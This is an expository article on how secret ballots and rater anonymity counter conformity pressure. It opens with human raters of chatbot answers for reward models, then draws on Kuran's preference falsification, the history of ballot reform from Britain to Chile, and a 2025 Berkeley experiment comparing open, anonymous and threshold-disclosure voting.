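# Secret ballots and rater anonymity as remedies for conformity pressure

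## Why people conform and which pressures secrecy can reach

A secret ballot prevents anyone from learning how a given person voted. Many countries adopted it in the nineteenth century to combat bribery and intimidation, and survey researchers use the same idea when they promise respondents anonymity. In both settings, people may otherwise say what others approve of instead of what they think. The same concern applies to people who grade the output of AI systems.

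Suppose an AI company pays a rater to compare two chatbot answers to a medical question. The rater finds answer A better because it is short and direct. Answer B gives the same advice with many warnings, and everything the rater has heard in training and from colleagues suggests that raters ought to prefer answers like B. The rater marks B. The company adds this choice to the data for a reward model, which learns from such comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. The company then uses the reward model to train the chatbot.

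A rater's private preference is what they would choose or say if nobody else's reaction mattered. Their expressed preference is the vote, answer or rating they actually give. Conformity pressure is anything that pulls an expressed preference towards what a group or authority approves of. Suppose a rater privately prefers answer A but, under this pressure, marks answer B because it contains warnings. In the finished dataset, that mark looks exactly like one from a rater who really likes warnings.

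### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran supplied the usual term, preference falsification, for conveying a preference other than the one a person privately holds. His 1989 paper, *Sparks and prairie fires*, equates the private preference with "the position he would take in a secret ballot", so secrecy is part of the theory's basic definitions.

In Kuran's model a person chooses a public position y, given a private preference x, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

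V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

Both positions lie on a scale from 0 to 1. R is reputational utility, the rewards and punishments that come with a public stand. N is the utility of integrity, which is highest when y equals x and falls as the gap widens, so people who falsify lose more of it the further their private view lies from what they say. The model omits the benefits of the political outcome because one person among many has almost no effect on it.

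Kuran built a model to explain why revolutions take the world by surprise. In September 1977, for example, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the model, the reputational reward for backing the government or the opposition grows with the share of people who openly back that side, so each person who hides their real preference adds to the pressure on others. In one worked example, nobody openly opposes the government at first, but once people expect the opposition to have more than 20 per cent support, they change sides one after another until the government has no open supporters left.

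The integrity term distinguishes Kuran's theory from a rival one by Gordon Tullock, in which people follow reputation alone and switch sides as soon as the other side offers the better reputation. Kuran points out that some of the Shah's supporters held out at great risk even after his fall. He argues that these were the people whose integrity would have suffered most from switching.

Kuran (1987) had earlier applied the same idea to voting in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, arguing that under open voting a policy with few private supporters might win strong public support, and that secret voting "eliminates this possibility". This strong claim relies on treating the private preference as given. Rasmusen (1998), discussing Kuran's later book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, objected that the book mostly takes its basic kinds of utility for granted and called one of them, expressive utility,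 problematic. The objection also applies to secrecy, because if a person's sense of what is honest or decent to say already comes from the group, voting in secret will not reveal a preference free of the group's influence.

### Four sources of conformity

The rater's mark for B has several possible explanations, and secrecy would help with only some of them.

The rater may expect consequences from an audience. A supervisor might compare the marks with the guidelines, colleagues might find the choice odd, or the rater might get less work next month. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard named this pressure normative influence, an influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another". In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), which restates a model from the 1950s, Kelman uses "compliance" for behaviour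 meant to gain reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. Compliance tends to appear only where the influencing party can observe the behaviour, directly or indirectly.

A rater may also treat other people's choices as information, reasoning, for example, that whoever wrote the guidelines might know that patients misread blunt advice. Deutsch and Gerard call this informational influence, and they thought both kinds of influence were at work in Solomon Asch's experiments, where people judged the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Informational influence can work even when nobody sees the rater's choice. Its normal result, according to the BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, is private acceptance, a real change of opinion. A rater who first liked A but came to think B better is giving a sincere opinion, so keeping that rater's mark secret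 doesn't change it. Hiding the other raters' marks until everyone has finished might, but that is a separate measure, which an organiser can take with or without a secret ballot.

A third possibility is an internalised norm, a social rule that a person follows without an audience, from conviction, habit or self-image. The rater may feel that a responsible person picks the careful answer. Deutsch and Gerard note that people try to meet their own expectations as well as other people's, and that failing to do so can bring anxiety or guilt. Kelman argues that internalised behaviour tends to appear whenever the values behind it are relevant, whether or not anyone is watching. Kelman also describes an intermediate process, identification, in which people accept influence to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. Identification needs no observer, but the relationship has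 to be on the person's mind. A rater who is proud of belonging to a safety team might mark B even when alone at home, if the task brings the team to mind.

Kelman tested these distinctions in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither. The change of opinion depended on surveillance when the speaker had power over rewards, on having the speaker in mind when the speaker was attractive, and on neither when the speaker was credible. Secrecy would have removed the change in the group that heard the powerful speaker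 and left most of it in the group that heard the credible one. However, each student heard only one taped message, while a rater may work under the same guidelines for months, which gives compliance time to become a habit.

The last source is perceived identifiability, which is how likely a person thinks it is that their answer will be traced to them. It affects how much the audience matters but, unlike the other sources, gives nobody a reason to favour B. A person's estimate can be too high or too low. Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would fall when a person *perceives* that nobody can identify the judgement, and many of the subjects in their anonymous condition did not realise that they were anonymous.

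*Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions* (Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) models a vote in which one option carries a stigma, such as a university committee's vote on whether to expand its diversity programmes. The harm a voter suffers from stigma is the product of how much the voter minds it, the probability the audience assigns to that voter having chosen the stigmatised option, and a factor that grows as the option loses support. The factor is 2 when half the voters choose the option and 10 when a tenth do. If the organisers publish only totals, a voter's choice cannot change what the audience believes about that voter in particular, so stigma gives no reason to vote either way. The model treats loss of privacy as a separate harm, which affects anyone whose vote appears in the record, including people who voted the popular way.

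In the model, everyone who takes part in an anonymous vote votes truthfully, partly because the payoffs leave out norms that voters have internalized. The payoffs do include a benefit from voting in line with one's own information. If they also included a term for internalized norms, anonymity alone would no longer guarantee truthful voting.

Secrecy directly weakens the pressure from an audience's rewards and punishments by hiding who gave which answer, but only to the extent that people believe their answers are hidden. It does not directly affect informational influence or internalised norms. It may have an indirect effect over time, since a secret vote may show that a rule has less support than everyone assumed, and people may then hold to it less firmly.

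### Anonymous, confidential, unobserved

A "secret" answer can be anonymous, confidential or unobserved, and each kind of secrecy hides the answer from the audience in a different way. An answer is anonymous when nobody, including the collector, can link it to the person who gave it. It is confidential when the collector can make the link but promises not to reveal it. It is unobserved when nobody sees the person make the choice, even if a record of it exists afterwards.

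Anonymity, confidentiality and being unobserved can each occur without the others. In *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a comparison of online interview methods, interviewers on video could see people's faces but did not know their names. Those interviewees were observed but anonymous, at least to an interviewer who did not recognise them. The researchers had expected the camera to raise privacy concerns and found no evidence that it did. An interviewer who writes down a householder's name, asks the questions in person and promises not to share the answers offers only confidentiality. A person who fills in a signed statement alone at home, for publication, is unobserved but has neither anonymity nor confidentiality.

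Votes in British elections are unobserved and confidential, but not anonymous. Wychavon District Council, an English local authority, explains that voters may mark the ballot paper unseen, but that polling staff write each voter's electoral number on a list beside the number of the ballot paper, so that officials can trace suspicious papers if someone alleges fraud. The law protects this link through the provisions headed *Parliamentary and Local Government Franchise and its Exercise*, which forbid anyone attending the count to try to find out the number on the back of a ballot paper.

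Teorell, Ziblatt and Lehoucq (2016), in *An Introduction to Special Issue*, set a stricter standard, under which a secret choice is "unidentifiable because it is unobservable". They add that voters must also be unable to prove how they voted, even if they want to. Otherwise, buyers could still pay for votes and ask for proof.

Researchers who collect sensitive answers often treat these safeguards as separate. *Project YOURLIFE*, a survey of young people about relationships and sexuality, asks for no names and also instructs teachers not to walk around the computer room while pupils answer. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, compared anonymity with confidentiality in a single experiment. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define anonymity and unobservability separately, though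 for messages on a network. The difference matters for the rater in the opening example, because someone who works alone at home while logged in to a company account is unobserved, but the company can still trace every mark.

### A small model of the reported answer

The following model is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it serves only to show how the pressures combine.

Let the rater answer on a scale from 1 (A is much better) to 7 (B is much better). The rater's private view is t, meaning the answer they would give with neither an audience nor a norm pulling at them. The norm is n, and the reported answer is r. Moving away from one's own view is uncomfortable, and so is departing from the norm. Suppose the rater picks the r that makes the total discomfort smallest:

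(r − t)² + k(r − n)²

The number k is the weight of the norm relative to the private view. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives 2(r − t) + 2k(r − n) = 0, and therefore

r = (t + kn)/(1 + k), with k = aq + b.

Here a is the weight of the audience, q is how identifiable the rater believes they are, from 0 to 1, and b is the weight of the internalised norm. Secrecy changes only q. The rater ends up a fraction k/(1 + k) of the way from the private view to the norm.

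In this example, t = 2, n = 6, a = 1 and b = 0.5. A rater who is certain of being identified has k = 1.5 and reports 4.4, on B's side of the midpoint. If the rater sees an even chance of being identified, k is 1 and the report is 4.0, at the midpoint. If the rater fully believes in the anonymity, k falls to 0.5 and the report to 3.3, on A's side. The table compares these results with those for a rater with no internalised norm and a rater with a very strong one.

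| Perceived identifiability (q) | Report if b = 0 | Report if b = 0.5 | Report if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Only the rater without an internalised norm returns to 2. For the rater with b = 3, anonymity moves the report by only 0.2, so a small difference between named and anonymous answers does not prove that conformity is weak. A half-believed promise of anonymity gives less than half the benefit. In the middle column, reducing q from 1 to 0.5 lowers the report by 0.4, and reducing it from 0.5 to 0 lowers the report by almost 0.7 more. Averaging many reports does not cancel the pull, because every rater moves towards the same norm.

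In this model, a researcher who varies only secrecy cannot tell an internalised norm from a sincere opinion. For example, a rater with a private view of 3.33, no internalised norm and an audience weight of two thirds also reports 4.4, 4.0 and 3.3 at the three levels of q, and matches the rater in the middle column at every level in between. Under Kuran's definition the question does not arise, because the private preference is whatever the person would put in a secret ballot, here 3.3. The researcher also cannot be sure that q has reached zero. *Anonymity versus Privacy in the Dictator Game*, a study of economic experiments on giving, notes that nobody knows how far participants still feel watched under even the strongest anonymity.

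The model does not cover informational influence, because that changes t itself. If colleagues persuade the rater that warnings help patients, and t rises from 2 to 4, the rater reports 4.7 with b still at 0.5 and complete trust in anonymity. That is closer to the norm than the 4.4 the rater reported when unpersuaded and certain of being identified.

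## The secret ballot and what it changed in elections

Since the 1850s, governments have tried to stop landlords, employers and party agents from finding out how people vote. This took several reforms, and many countries had only some of them for decades. The results provide a long record of what people do once others can no longer easily trace their choices.

### The parts of a secret ballot

Before 1872, British voters chose aloud, usually in or in front of the town hall but sometimes in a church or marketplace. The voter named a candidate before officials and party poll watchers, while a clerk wrote the voter's name, occupation and address beside the choice. Teorell and colleagues point out that such a register exposes voters both on the day and whenever somebody later looks them up in the archive. According to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*, the Ballot Act received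 royal assent on 18 July 1872. It replaced the spoken vote with a paper one, but people who could not read still told the clerk their choice, often with party agents listening.

Written ballots do little to keep votes secret if the parties supply them. In most American states after the Civil War, each party printed its own ballot in a distinctive size and colour so that poll watchers could recognise it. A party's agent could follow a bribed voter to the ballot box and pay him on the way out. In parts of rural Germany, voters had to get their ballots from the candidates or their agents, and a poor man could often find only the squire's ballot. When Costa Rica introduced paper ballots in 1925 and let the parties supply them, a newspaper there called the plan "a caricature of the secret ballot".

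The remedy came from Victoria, a self-governing British colony in Australia, whose Legislative Council passed a secret ballot law in 1856. Under this system, later called the Australian ballot, the state prints identical papers that list every candidate, hands them out only at the polling place, and lets the voter mark them in private. Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt it for all its elections, in 1888. Thirty-six states had it within a decade, but South Carolina did not adopt it until 1950. France and some other countries used a different method, in which each party or candidate has a separate ballot and the voter puts one into a uniform envelope.

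Even a uniform ballot keeps a vote secret only if the voter can mark it in private and it is deposited securely. Imperial Germany used paper ballots from 1871, but the law had the chairman of the election panel, not the voter, drop the ballot into the urn, which gave an experienced chairman many chances to work out the vote. A law of 1903 introduced standard envelopes and a more secure booth. The urns remained a problem for another ten years, because ballots in a small urn pile up in order of arrival, and an official who remembers the order of the voters can match ballots to voters. Germany required standard urns in 1913. In the same year France introduced a secure envelope and the *isoloir*, a screened compartment inside the polling station. Until then, French officials had sometimes recognised ballots by their colour, size or thickness and passed the information to local notables, who were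 often the voter's landlord or employer.

Teorell and colleagues decline to give a table of dates for the secret ballot because its parts were introduced separately. Sweden's date of reform, for example, could be 1866, when the country moved to written ballots for direct elections, 1911, when it required proper screens, or around 1970, when it began printing standard ballots and envelopes.

The political scientist Stein Rokkan set out two conditions for a secret ballot. Voters must be able to hide their choice from people who might punish them for it, and they must be unable to prove it even to people they would like to tell. The second condition restricts voters, but it protects them from threats as well as bribes. If voters could prove their choice, an employer could ask every worker for proof and treat a refusal as a vote for the other side. Sweden still fails the second condition because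 voters there may pick up a party's ballot in full view of others, although nobody suspects the parties or the authorities of systematic spying.

### Chile in 1958

The most detailed evidence that secrecy changed votes comes from Chile. Much of its farmland belonged to large estates whose permanent workers, the *inquilinos*, lived on the land under long and often hereditary arrangements. Most of them probably considered themselves better off than migrant labourers, and a landlord could expel them. The law required voters to be literate, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, registered them to vote, and went to the polls with them on election day. Each party issued its own ballot, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted, though often the landlord handed him one.

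Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explained why employers, and not party agents, controlled these votes. A landlord cannot watch his workers all day, so he pays them somewhat more than they could earn elsewhere, which gives them a reason to work hard and keep the job. Once they have something to lose, he can also threaten to take it away if they vote for the wrong party. A simpler version of the model appears in Baland and Robinson (2011), *The Political Value of Land*. A worker who stays and obeys gets his outside income plus an extra amount E. If he leaves, he gets the outside income, the price p that a party would pay him for his vote, and the satisfaction s of voting as he likes. He therefore obeys as long as

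E ≥ p + s.

The landlord already pays E to get the farm work done, so if E is large enough, the vote costs him nothing extra. This also explains why parties found it cheaper to deal with landlords than to bribe voters one at a time. Parties could offer a landlord favourable policies or a seat in Congress instead of cash.

On 31 May 1958 Chile replaced the party ballots with a single official ballot that carried every party's list. If landlords controlled votes, the right-wing parties should have done better before the reform in places with many inquilinos, and lost that advantage afterwards. Baland and Robinson tested this with the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, leaving out those whose census and electoral boundaries they could not match with certainty. They counted the Conservatives and Liberals as the right, and divided the municipalities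 at the median ratio of inquilinos to registered voters.

| Municipalities | Right's share, 1957 (%) | Right's share, 1965 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos | 32.1 | 15.9 | −16.2 |
| More inquilinos | 49.1 | 18.8 | −30.3 |
| Difference | 17.0 | 2.9 | −14.1 |

In Colchagua, a province of large estates, the right's vote share fell from 70.2 per cent to 22.5 per cent. The right lost heavily everywhere, so the extra 14.1 points it lost where there were many inquilinos are a better measure of the ballot's effect than the fall in one province.

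A regression that compares each municipality with itself over time gives a similar result. In 1957, each additional percentage point in the ratio of inquilinos to voters went with about 0.44 points more for the right, so a municipality one standard deviation above another in this ratio would have given the right about six points more. By 1965 this effect had fallen to about zero. In the main estimate, municipalities with more farm workers of other kinds gave the right slightly less support in 1957, and by 1965 the estimates for the two groups of workers no longer differed detectably. This makes it less likely that the result reflects a general change of mood among the rural poor.

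The table still shows a gap of 2.9 points between localities in 1965, and in a simple plot of all the municipalities the slope falls from 0.52 to 0.15 but remains clearly above zero. Baland and Robinson's conclusion that the difference "completely disappeared" is therefore a little too strong for the raw figures.

A more serious problem is that the electoral figures did not show how many inquilinos voted, so the researchers had to estimate the number. The electorate also grew between the two elections. If most of the new voters were not inquilinos, the right's share could have fallen without any inquilino changing his vote. The researchers tried six sets of assumptions about who had registered and considered two the most relevant. If registration grew at the same rate in every class, the influence of inquilinos fell by 0.44. If the share of inquilinos who voted stayed constant and all the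 growth in registration came from other people, it fell by 0.37, which is still statistically significant.

The estimates weaken when the regression adds controls such as population and allows each province its own swing between 1957 and 1965, since the provinces with the most inquilinos might have turned against the right for some other reason. The fall is then 0.29 and still significant if registration grew equally, but only 0.16 under the other assumption, with a standard error just as large. Baland and Robinson call the test very demanding because it compares only municipalities in the same province, and inquilinos were concentrated in certain provinces. Even so, it leaves the size of the effect much less certain than it appears from the table.

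Voters' options had also changed. The Christian Democratic Party, formed in 1957 from several smaller groups, adopted a reforming Catholic programme in the 1960s that appealed to women and rural voters. Its average share across the provinces, counting its forerunners in 1957, rose from 8.7 per cent to 35.8 per cent. In the northern Central Valley, which includes Colchagua, it rose from 4.8 to 40.8 per cent. Baland and Robinson see this as support for their account, because freed inquilinos would be most likely to choose the Christian Democrats. But some inquilinos may have voted sincerely for the right in 1957 and later switched to a party that had not been a serious option then. Comparing municipalities controls for a uniform national swing, but not for one that was especially strong among estate workers.

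The effect also took time. The Conservative Jorge Alessandri still won the 1958 presidential election, by 33,416 votes out of more than 1.2 million. When the researchers added the 1961 parliamentary election, they found that the influence of inquilinos fell less in that year than in 1965, and in several versions of the model the 1961 fall was not significant. They had expected this because politics might take time to adjust. Workers may also have wanted to see an election or two pass without expulsions before trusting the new ballot.

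### The price of an estate with votes

If owning an estate also brought control over votes, buyers should have paid more for it, and land prices should have fallen once the ballot became secret. Baland and Robinson collected 1,117 advertisements for farms of more than 50 hectares from the newspaper *El Mercurio*, covering August 1956 to December 1960. Adjusted for inflation, the average price per hectare fell by 36 per cent after the reform, from 171,000 to 109,000 pesos, and the median fell by about 30 per cent.

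Land had been more expensive in provinces with many inquilinos, and it lost more value there after the reform. Once the regression accounts for inquilinos, the reform has no separate effect on prices. Inquilinos made up 12.4 per cent of the agricultural workforce on average. The researchers use this figure and the size of the relationship between inquilinos and land prices to estimate that political benefits had accounted for about a quarter of the value of land.

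The figures are rough. The advertisements give asking prices, not sale prices, and many farms never appeared in the newspaper. Inflation was high, and the researchers had to estimate weekly price indices from annual ones. Landowners might also have feared that freer elections would bring a left-wing government and the break-up of large estates. Baland and Robinson reply that the stock market rose slightly after the 1958 election and that no law allowed estates to be expropriated for size alone until July 1967. They concede that they cannot entirely rule out another explanation, that investors who had bought land as protection against inflation sold it when prices became more stable.

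They also checked the estimate against the price of votes in Chilean cities early in the century, when parties bought them openly. They took a price of 40 to 100 pesos in 1915, adjusted it for inflation and the larger electorate, and calculated how much a large estate in three central provinces would have gained from the votes it controlled. The gain was 3.7 to 13.2 per cent of the farm's value counting only the inquilinos, 7.4 to 26.4 per cent adding one relative's vote for each inquilino, and 10.1 to 41.0 per cent counting every employee on the estate. A quarter is therefore plausible if landlords controlled more than the inquilinos' own votes. The calculation also assumes that a favour to a landlord in 1957 was worth about as much as a bribe in a city 40 years earlier.

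### Bribery gives way to other methods

In *The Secret Ballot and the Market for Votes at 19th-Century British Elections*, Kam (2016) collected bribe prices and campaign spending from more than 500 parliamentary elections. Many of the details came from petitions challenging the results. Teorell and colleagues report that the introduction of the secret ballot in 1872 halved the price of a bribe, to below the level of wages. This may be because candidates would pay less for a promise they couldn't check.

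Kam found that under the secret ballot, candidates moved their spending from buying votes to buying turnout, which means paying likely supporters to come to the polls. They also spent a larger share on food and drink for voters. Candidates paid for turnout because anyone could still see who had come to the polls, even though the ballot hid how each person voted.

In *Illicit Tactics as Substitutes*, Teorell and Kuo (2017) used disputes over elections to the House of Representatives from 1860 to 1930 to measure several kinds of fraud, and found that American politicians also adapted to the secret ballot. The Australian ballot reduced vote-buying and intimidation, as did laws that took the vote away from some groups. But the new ballot also increased fraud in registration and ballot handling, such as padding the electoral roll and stuffing ballot boxes, which can be done without knowing how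 anyone voted.

Petitions are an imperfect record because the losing side filed most of them and could complain only about what someone had noticed. Under a secret ballot, a bribe may be harder to prove as well as less worth paying, so a decline in complaints probably reflects a real decline in bribery, but not necessarily one of the same size. After Costa Rica adopted the Australian ballot in 1927, parties stopped complaining about matters such as polling stations opening late and turned to more serious charges, including the coercion of voters. This finding comes from a statistical model of more than 1,200 accusations made between 1901 and 1948.

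Evidence on another kind of fraud suggests the opposite. Ferlenga and Knight (2025), in *Vote Early and Vote Often?*, studied "repeaters", people who voted in more than one American state. States adopted a common election day in November at different times, and slow travel made it hard to vote in two states on the same day. Turnout in a county fell when the nearest neighbouring state adopted the common day, which suggests that some earlier votes came from repeaters. The effect was stronger in states without a secret ballot, so secrecy may already have reduced this fraud elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because a party that hires a repeater has to trust him to vote as agreed, while a corrupt official who stuffs a ballot box marks the papers himself.

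In Brazil the new ballot made voting harder for some of the people it was supposed to protect. The country adopted the Australian ballot in 1955, first for presidential and vice-presidential elections. Teorell and colleagues describe research by Daniel Gingerich, who found from municipal data that blank and invalid votes increased, presumably because people who could not read had trouble with the official ballot. The parties' own ballots had exposed voters' choices but required no reading. The right lost strength in Congress, as it had in Chile, but part of the change may have come from poor voters whose ballots no longer counted.

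### Turnout and representation

In the United States, turnout fell after the reform, and researchers disagree about why. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, argues that many people had voted because parties paid them to. When parties could no longer check how people voted, they stopped paying, and many voters stayed at home because voting takes time and effort and one vote hardly ever decides an election. After allowing for other electoral laws, he attributes a seven-percentage-point fall in turnout at elections for state governor to the secret ballot.

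Some of the missing voters may have taken money to stay away. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser found examples of this in newspaper reports from New York State after its 1890 reform. This fits the British pattern, since a party that cannot see how people vote can still check whether they voted.

Reed (2015), in *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis*, offers a different explanation. American states used two forms of the Australian ballot. The "party column" form listed all of a party's candidates together under its name, while the "office bloc" form grouped candidates by office, so voters had to find a name in each contest. In elections for governor between 1870 and 1910, turnout fell significantly in states with the office bloc but not in those with the party column. Both forms hid the vote, so if the end of bribery had been the main cause, turnout should have fallen under both.

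This is a serious problem for the vote-market account, but it doesn't refute it, because the states chose their own ballot forms and those that picked the office bloc may have differed in other ways. The earlier size of the market for votes is also uncertain. An 1892 estimate was that 16 per cent of Connecticut's voters were for sale, at prices from two to twenty dollars. By other estimates, 30 to 75 per cent of the votes in some crowded city districts were fraudulent. *Vote buying in nineteenth century US elections* questions such figures, and argues that scholars who wanted to explain the later decline in turnout used colourful anecdotes to discredit the high turnout of earlier years.

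Turnout rose in imperial Germany as the ballot became more secret. The main problem there was intimidation by employers and officials, and bribery mattered less. Threats may keep people from voting, and those people may return once secrecy makes the threats ineffective. Bribes bring people to the polls, so ending bribery can lower turnout. Turnout is therefore a poor general measure of how much pressure secrecy has removed.

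Moskowitz and Rogowski (2023), in *Ballot Reform, the Personal Vote, and Political Representation in the United States*, found no systematic effect of ballot reform on what Congress delivered to voters or on how its members behaved in office. Reformers in the United States had expected politicians to work harder for their districts once voters could choose among individual candidates. Under the old system, most people in effect voted for a whole party list. Moskowitz and Rogowski followed districts and legislators before and after their states changed the ballot, and compared them with others whose states had not yet done so. The benefits they examined included war pensions, post offices, and river and harbour projects. They also measured how often members missed votes, proposed bills and spoke, and how they voted on legislation.

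Earlier studies had reported large effects, but these could partly reflect existing differences between states and wider trends. For example, legislators from states that adopted the Australian ballot in 1890 went on to sponsor more private bills (measures that benefit particular people). But they had already sponsored more than their colleagues before the reform, and the number was also rising in states that had kept the old ballot. Moskowitz and Rogowski suggest that little changed because many voters had already found ways to split their votes between parties, newspaper advertising did not become more focused on individual candidates, and the parties gained more control over whose names appeared on the ballot. These findings concern politicians' conduct, so they do not contradict the evidence that bribery declined. They suggest that voters can gain the freedom to choose privately without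 getting noticeably different representatives, at least in the short run.

### Was the market for votes already dying?

Countries did not adopt the secret ballot at random. Aidt and Jensen (2015), in *From Open to Secret Ballot*, argue that rising incomes, the growth of cities and better schooling were already weakening the market for votes, and that reform came once few politicians had much reason to defend it. In their model, the price of a vote is

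p = Δ/λ.

Here Δ is how much better off the voter would be under the party he prefers, and λ is the value to him of a little more money. As people grow richer, λ falls and the price of a vote rises, doubling if λ falls by half. Buying votes then becomes less worthwhile for the party of the old elite, so it has less reason to oppose the secret ballot. In towns, workers can also find another employer more easily, and employers have more trouble watching them. In Germany, support for ballot reform tended to come from politicians whose districts did not depend on a few large employers.

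To test the argument, Aidt and Jensen examined when the vote became effectively secret in 14 countries, from the Netherlands in 1849 to France and Germany in 1913. In their model, a country with average characteristics has a 0.3 per cent chance of reform in any one year, which rises to 2.6 per cent if income per head is one standard deviation higher. Among the American states, a similar increase in income per worker raises the chance from 0.21 to 0.37 per cent. Extending the vote to more people, which they had also expected to encourage reform, did not reliably predict it.

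Aidt and Jensen then looked for evidence of the vote market in turnout. If development had already shrunk the market, the secret ballot should have reduced turnout less in richer and better-educated places. In the American data, the estimated fall in turnout is about 12 points in a state where people averaged three years of schooling, but less than two points where they averaged five. Before the reform, more schooling should have gone with lower turnout, because fewer people would have been selling their votes, but the estimates show the opposite. They suspect that educated people get more satisfaction from voting. For Britain, they compared the elections of 1868 and 1874 in 65 single-seat constituencies, using the number of people per house as a rough measure of urban growth. The effect was in the expected direction but narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

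This argument is a reason to be cautious about simply comparing elections before and after a reform, because some of the decline in bribery might have happened anyway. But if reform came only after the market for votes had shrunk, the same ballot might have had a larger effect a generation earlier.

The secret ballot appears to have done more than confirm a change that had already taken place. In Aidt and Jensen's model, economic development makes votes more expensive, so it would not explain Kam's finding that British bribe prices fell sharply with the Ballot Act. In Chile, economic change had almost ended parties' direct vote buying by the 1950s, but landlords still commanded their workers' votes in 1957, leaving that form of control for the secret ballot to address.

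### Patrons and public opinion

Almost all of this evidence concerns pressure from an identifiable person or organisation that wanted a particular vote and could punish or pay for it. An inquilino knew who might expel him and what for. In the small model of the rater, the audience's weight a is then very large, and open voting makes identification nearly certain, so reducing q can change the answer a great deal. Public opinion usually works differently. A voter may worry that neighbours will think less of him, although none of them has asked for his vote or would do anything definite if he refused it. This is close to the pressure John Stuart Mill wanted to keep when he argued that people should vote "under the eye and criticism of the public".

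The sources used to study ballot reform record little of the pressure to conform. Bribe prices describe a transaction between buyer and seller, and petitions describe offences that might overturn an election, which neighbours' disapproval would not. Some of the intimidation in imperial Germany came from outside the workplace. In western cities, Social Democrats put pressure on shopkeepers and artisans, which may be one reason some conservatives came to favour secrecy. But this pressure came from an organised party, and the turnout figures do not show how many shopkeepers changed their vote.

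The Chilean comparison is also limited by its design, because all 246 municipalities received the new ballot at the same time. If people everywhere had also been voting for right-wing parties before 1958 to avoid the disapproval of those around them, secrecy would have freed them in both groups of municipalities. Subtracting one group's fall from the other's would then have removed that effect from the 14.1 points. The effect would instead be part of the 16.2 points that the right lost where inquilinos were few, mixed with the rise of the Christian Democrats and everything else that changed in Chile over those eight years.

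## Open and secret votes when the pressure is public opinion

To measure the effect of disapproval alone, researchers need to compare a secret vote with an open vote on the same question, in a setting where nobody can bribe or evict a voter. Braghieri and colleagues held both kinds of vote at the University of California, Berkeley, in October and November 2025. They asked 298 undergraduates whether the university should let transgender women compete in women's college sports. Students could vote for or against the proposal, or abstain. They knew the totals would go to the Chancellor, who heads the university, and might influence its policy.

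On this campus, opposing the proposal carried a stigma. About 76 per cent of the students in the experiment called themselves liberal and 7 per cent conservative. Eighty per cent thought it was more acceptable to speak for the proposal than against it. In a separate survey of 1,593 Berkeley students, 45.5 per cent said that at least once or twice a month they felt unable to express an opinion because of how others at the university would respond.

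The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three arms. After the vote, they emailed everyone the totals and a list of the people in their arm. In the anonymous arm, the list gave only names. In the public arm, it also showed how each person had voted, with a blank beside the names of those who abstained. Students in the third arm could set a condition for disclosing their votes.

### Silence and switching

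| | Anonymous | Public | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 106 | 105 | 87 |
| Abstained (%) | 21.7 | 37.1 | 17.2 |
| Voted for the stigmatised option (% of all students) | 43.4 | 22.9 | 42.5 |
| Voted for the approved option (% of all students) | 34.9 | 40.0 | 40.2 |
| Approved option's share of votes cast (%) | 44.6 | 63.6 | 48.6 |

Publicity almost halved the number of votes for the stigmatised option and reversed the outcome. Students in the anonymous arm rejected the proposal by 46 votes to 37, while those in the public arm accepted it by 42 to 24.

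The stigmatised option's share of the vote was 20.5 percentage points lower in the public arm than in the anonymous arm, while abstention was 15.4 points higher and the approved option only 5.1 points higher. In Kuran's terms, more students seem to have hidden their preference than professed one they did not hold. These are net differences between two groups of students, so they could conceal some movement in other directions. For example, a few supporters of the proposal may have abstained because they disliked having any vote on record, while more of its opponents switched to supporting it than the net figures show. But the pattern suggests that the option to abstain mattered, because without it, students who kept quiet would have had to accept the stigma or vote for something they opposed.

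The difference in votes between the arms is better established than the reversal of the outcome. Chance alone would produce differences this large at most about one time in a hundred. But the anonymous arm rejected the proposal by only nine votes out of 83, so another group of Berkeley students might have narrowly accepted it even in secret. The sample was smaller than planned because the university's laboratory could not recruit enough people. It also came from a single campus with ten liberals for every conservative, and the students voted on a single issue. Where opinion is more evenly divided, publicity might push people in different directions and hardly change the totals.

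### Disclosure with safety in numbers

Anonymity is a drawback for an institution that wants to know who supported a decision, for instance when it chooses its next leaders. The third arm tested a compromise that Braghieri and colleagues call threshold majority voting.

Students first voted. Those who did not abstain then chose a threshold, the smallest share of the other voters who had to agree with them before their vote could appear beside their name. At 0 per cent the vote would always appear, and at 100 per cent it never would. Students set the threshold by answering whether they would disclose their vote if at least a certain percentage agreed. The survey raised or lowered the percentage after each answer until the range had narrowed to five points, and students then picked a figure within it.

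After the count, the researchers compared each student's threshold with the share of votes for that student's side. If the share was at least as high as the threshold, they printed the student's vote on the list. Otherwise they left a blank, as they did for abstainers. The stigmatised option, opposing the proposal, won 51.4 per cent of the votes in this arm, so the list showed the vote of an opponent with a threshold of 50 but not that of an opponent with the median threshold of 75. Supporters won 48.6 per cent and had a median threshold of 45, so the list showed the vote of a supporter with that threshold.

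Students in the threshold arm, a third of whom had their votes disclosed, voted much like those in the anonymous arm. The difference in votes for the stigmatised option was less than one percentage point and not statistically significant. But with so few students, the margin of error ran from about 15 points fewer votes under threshold voting to 13 points more, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable suppression of votes.

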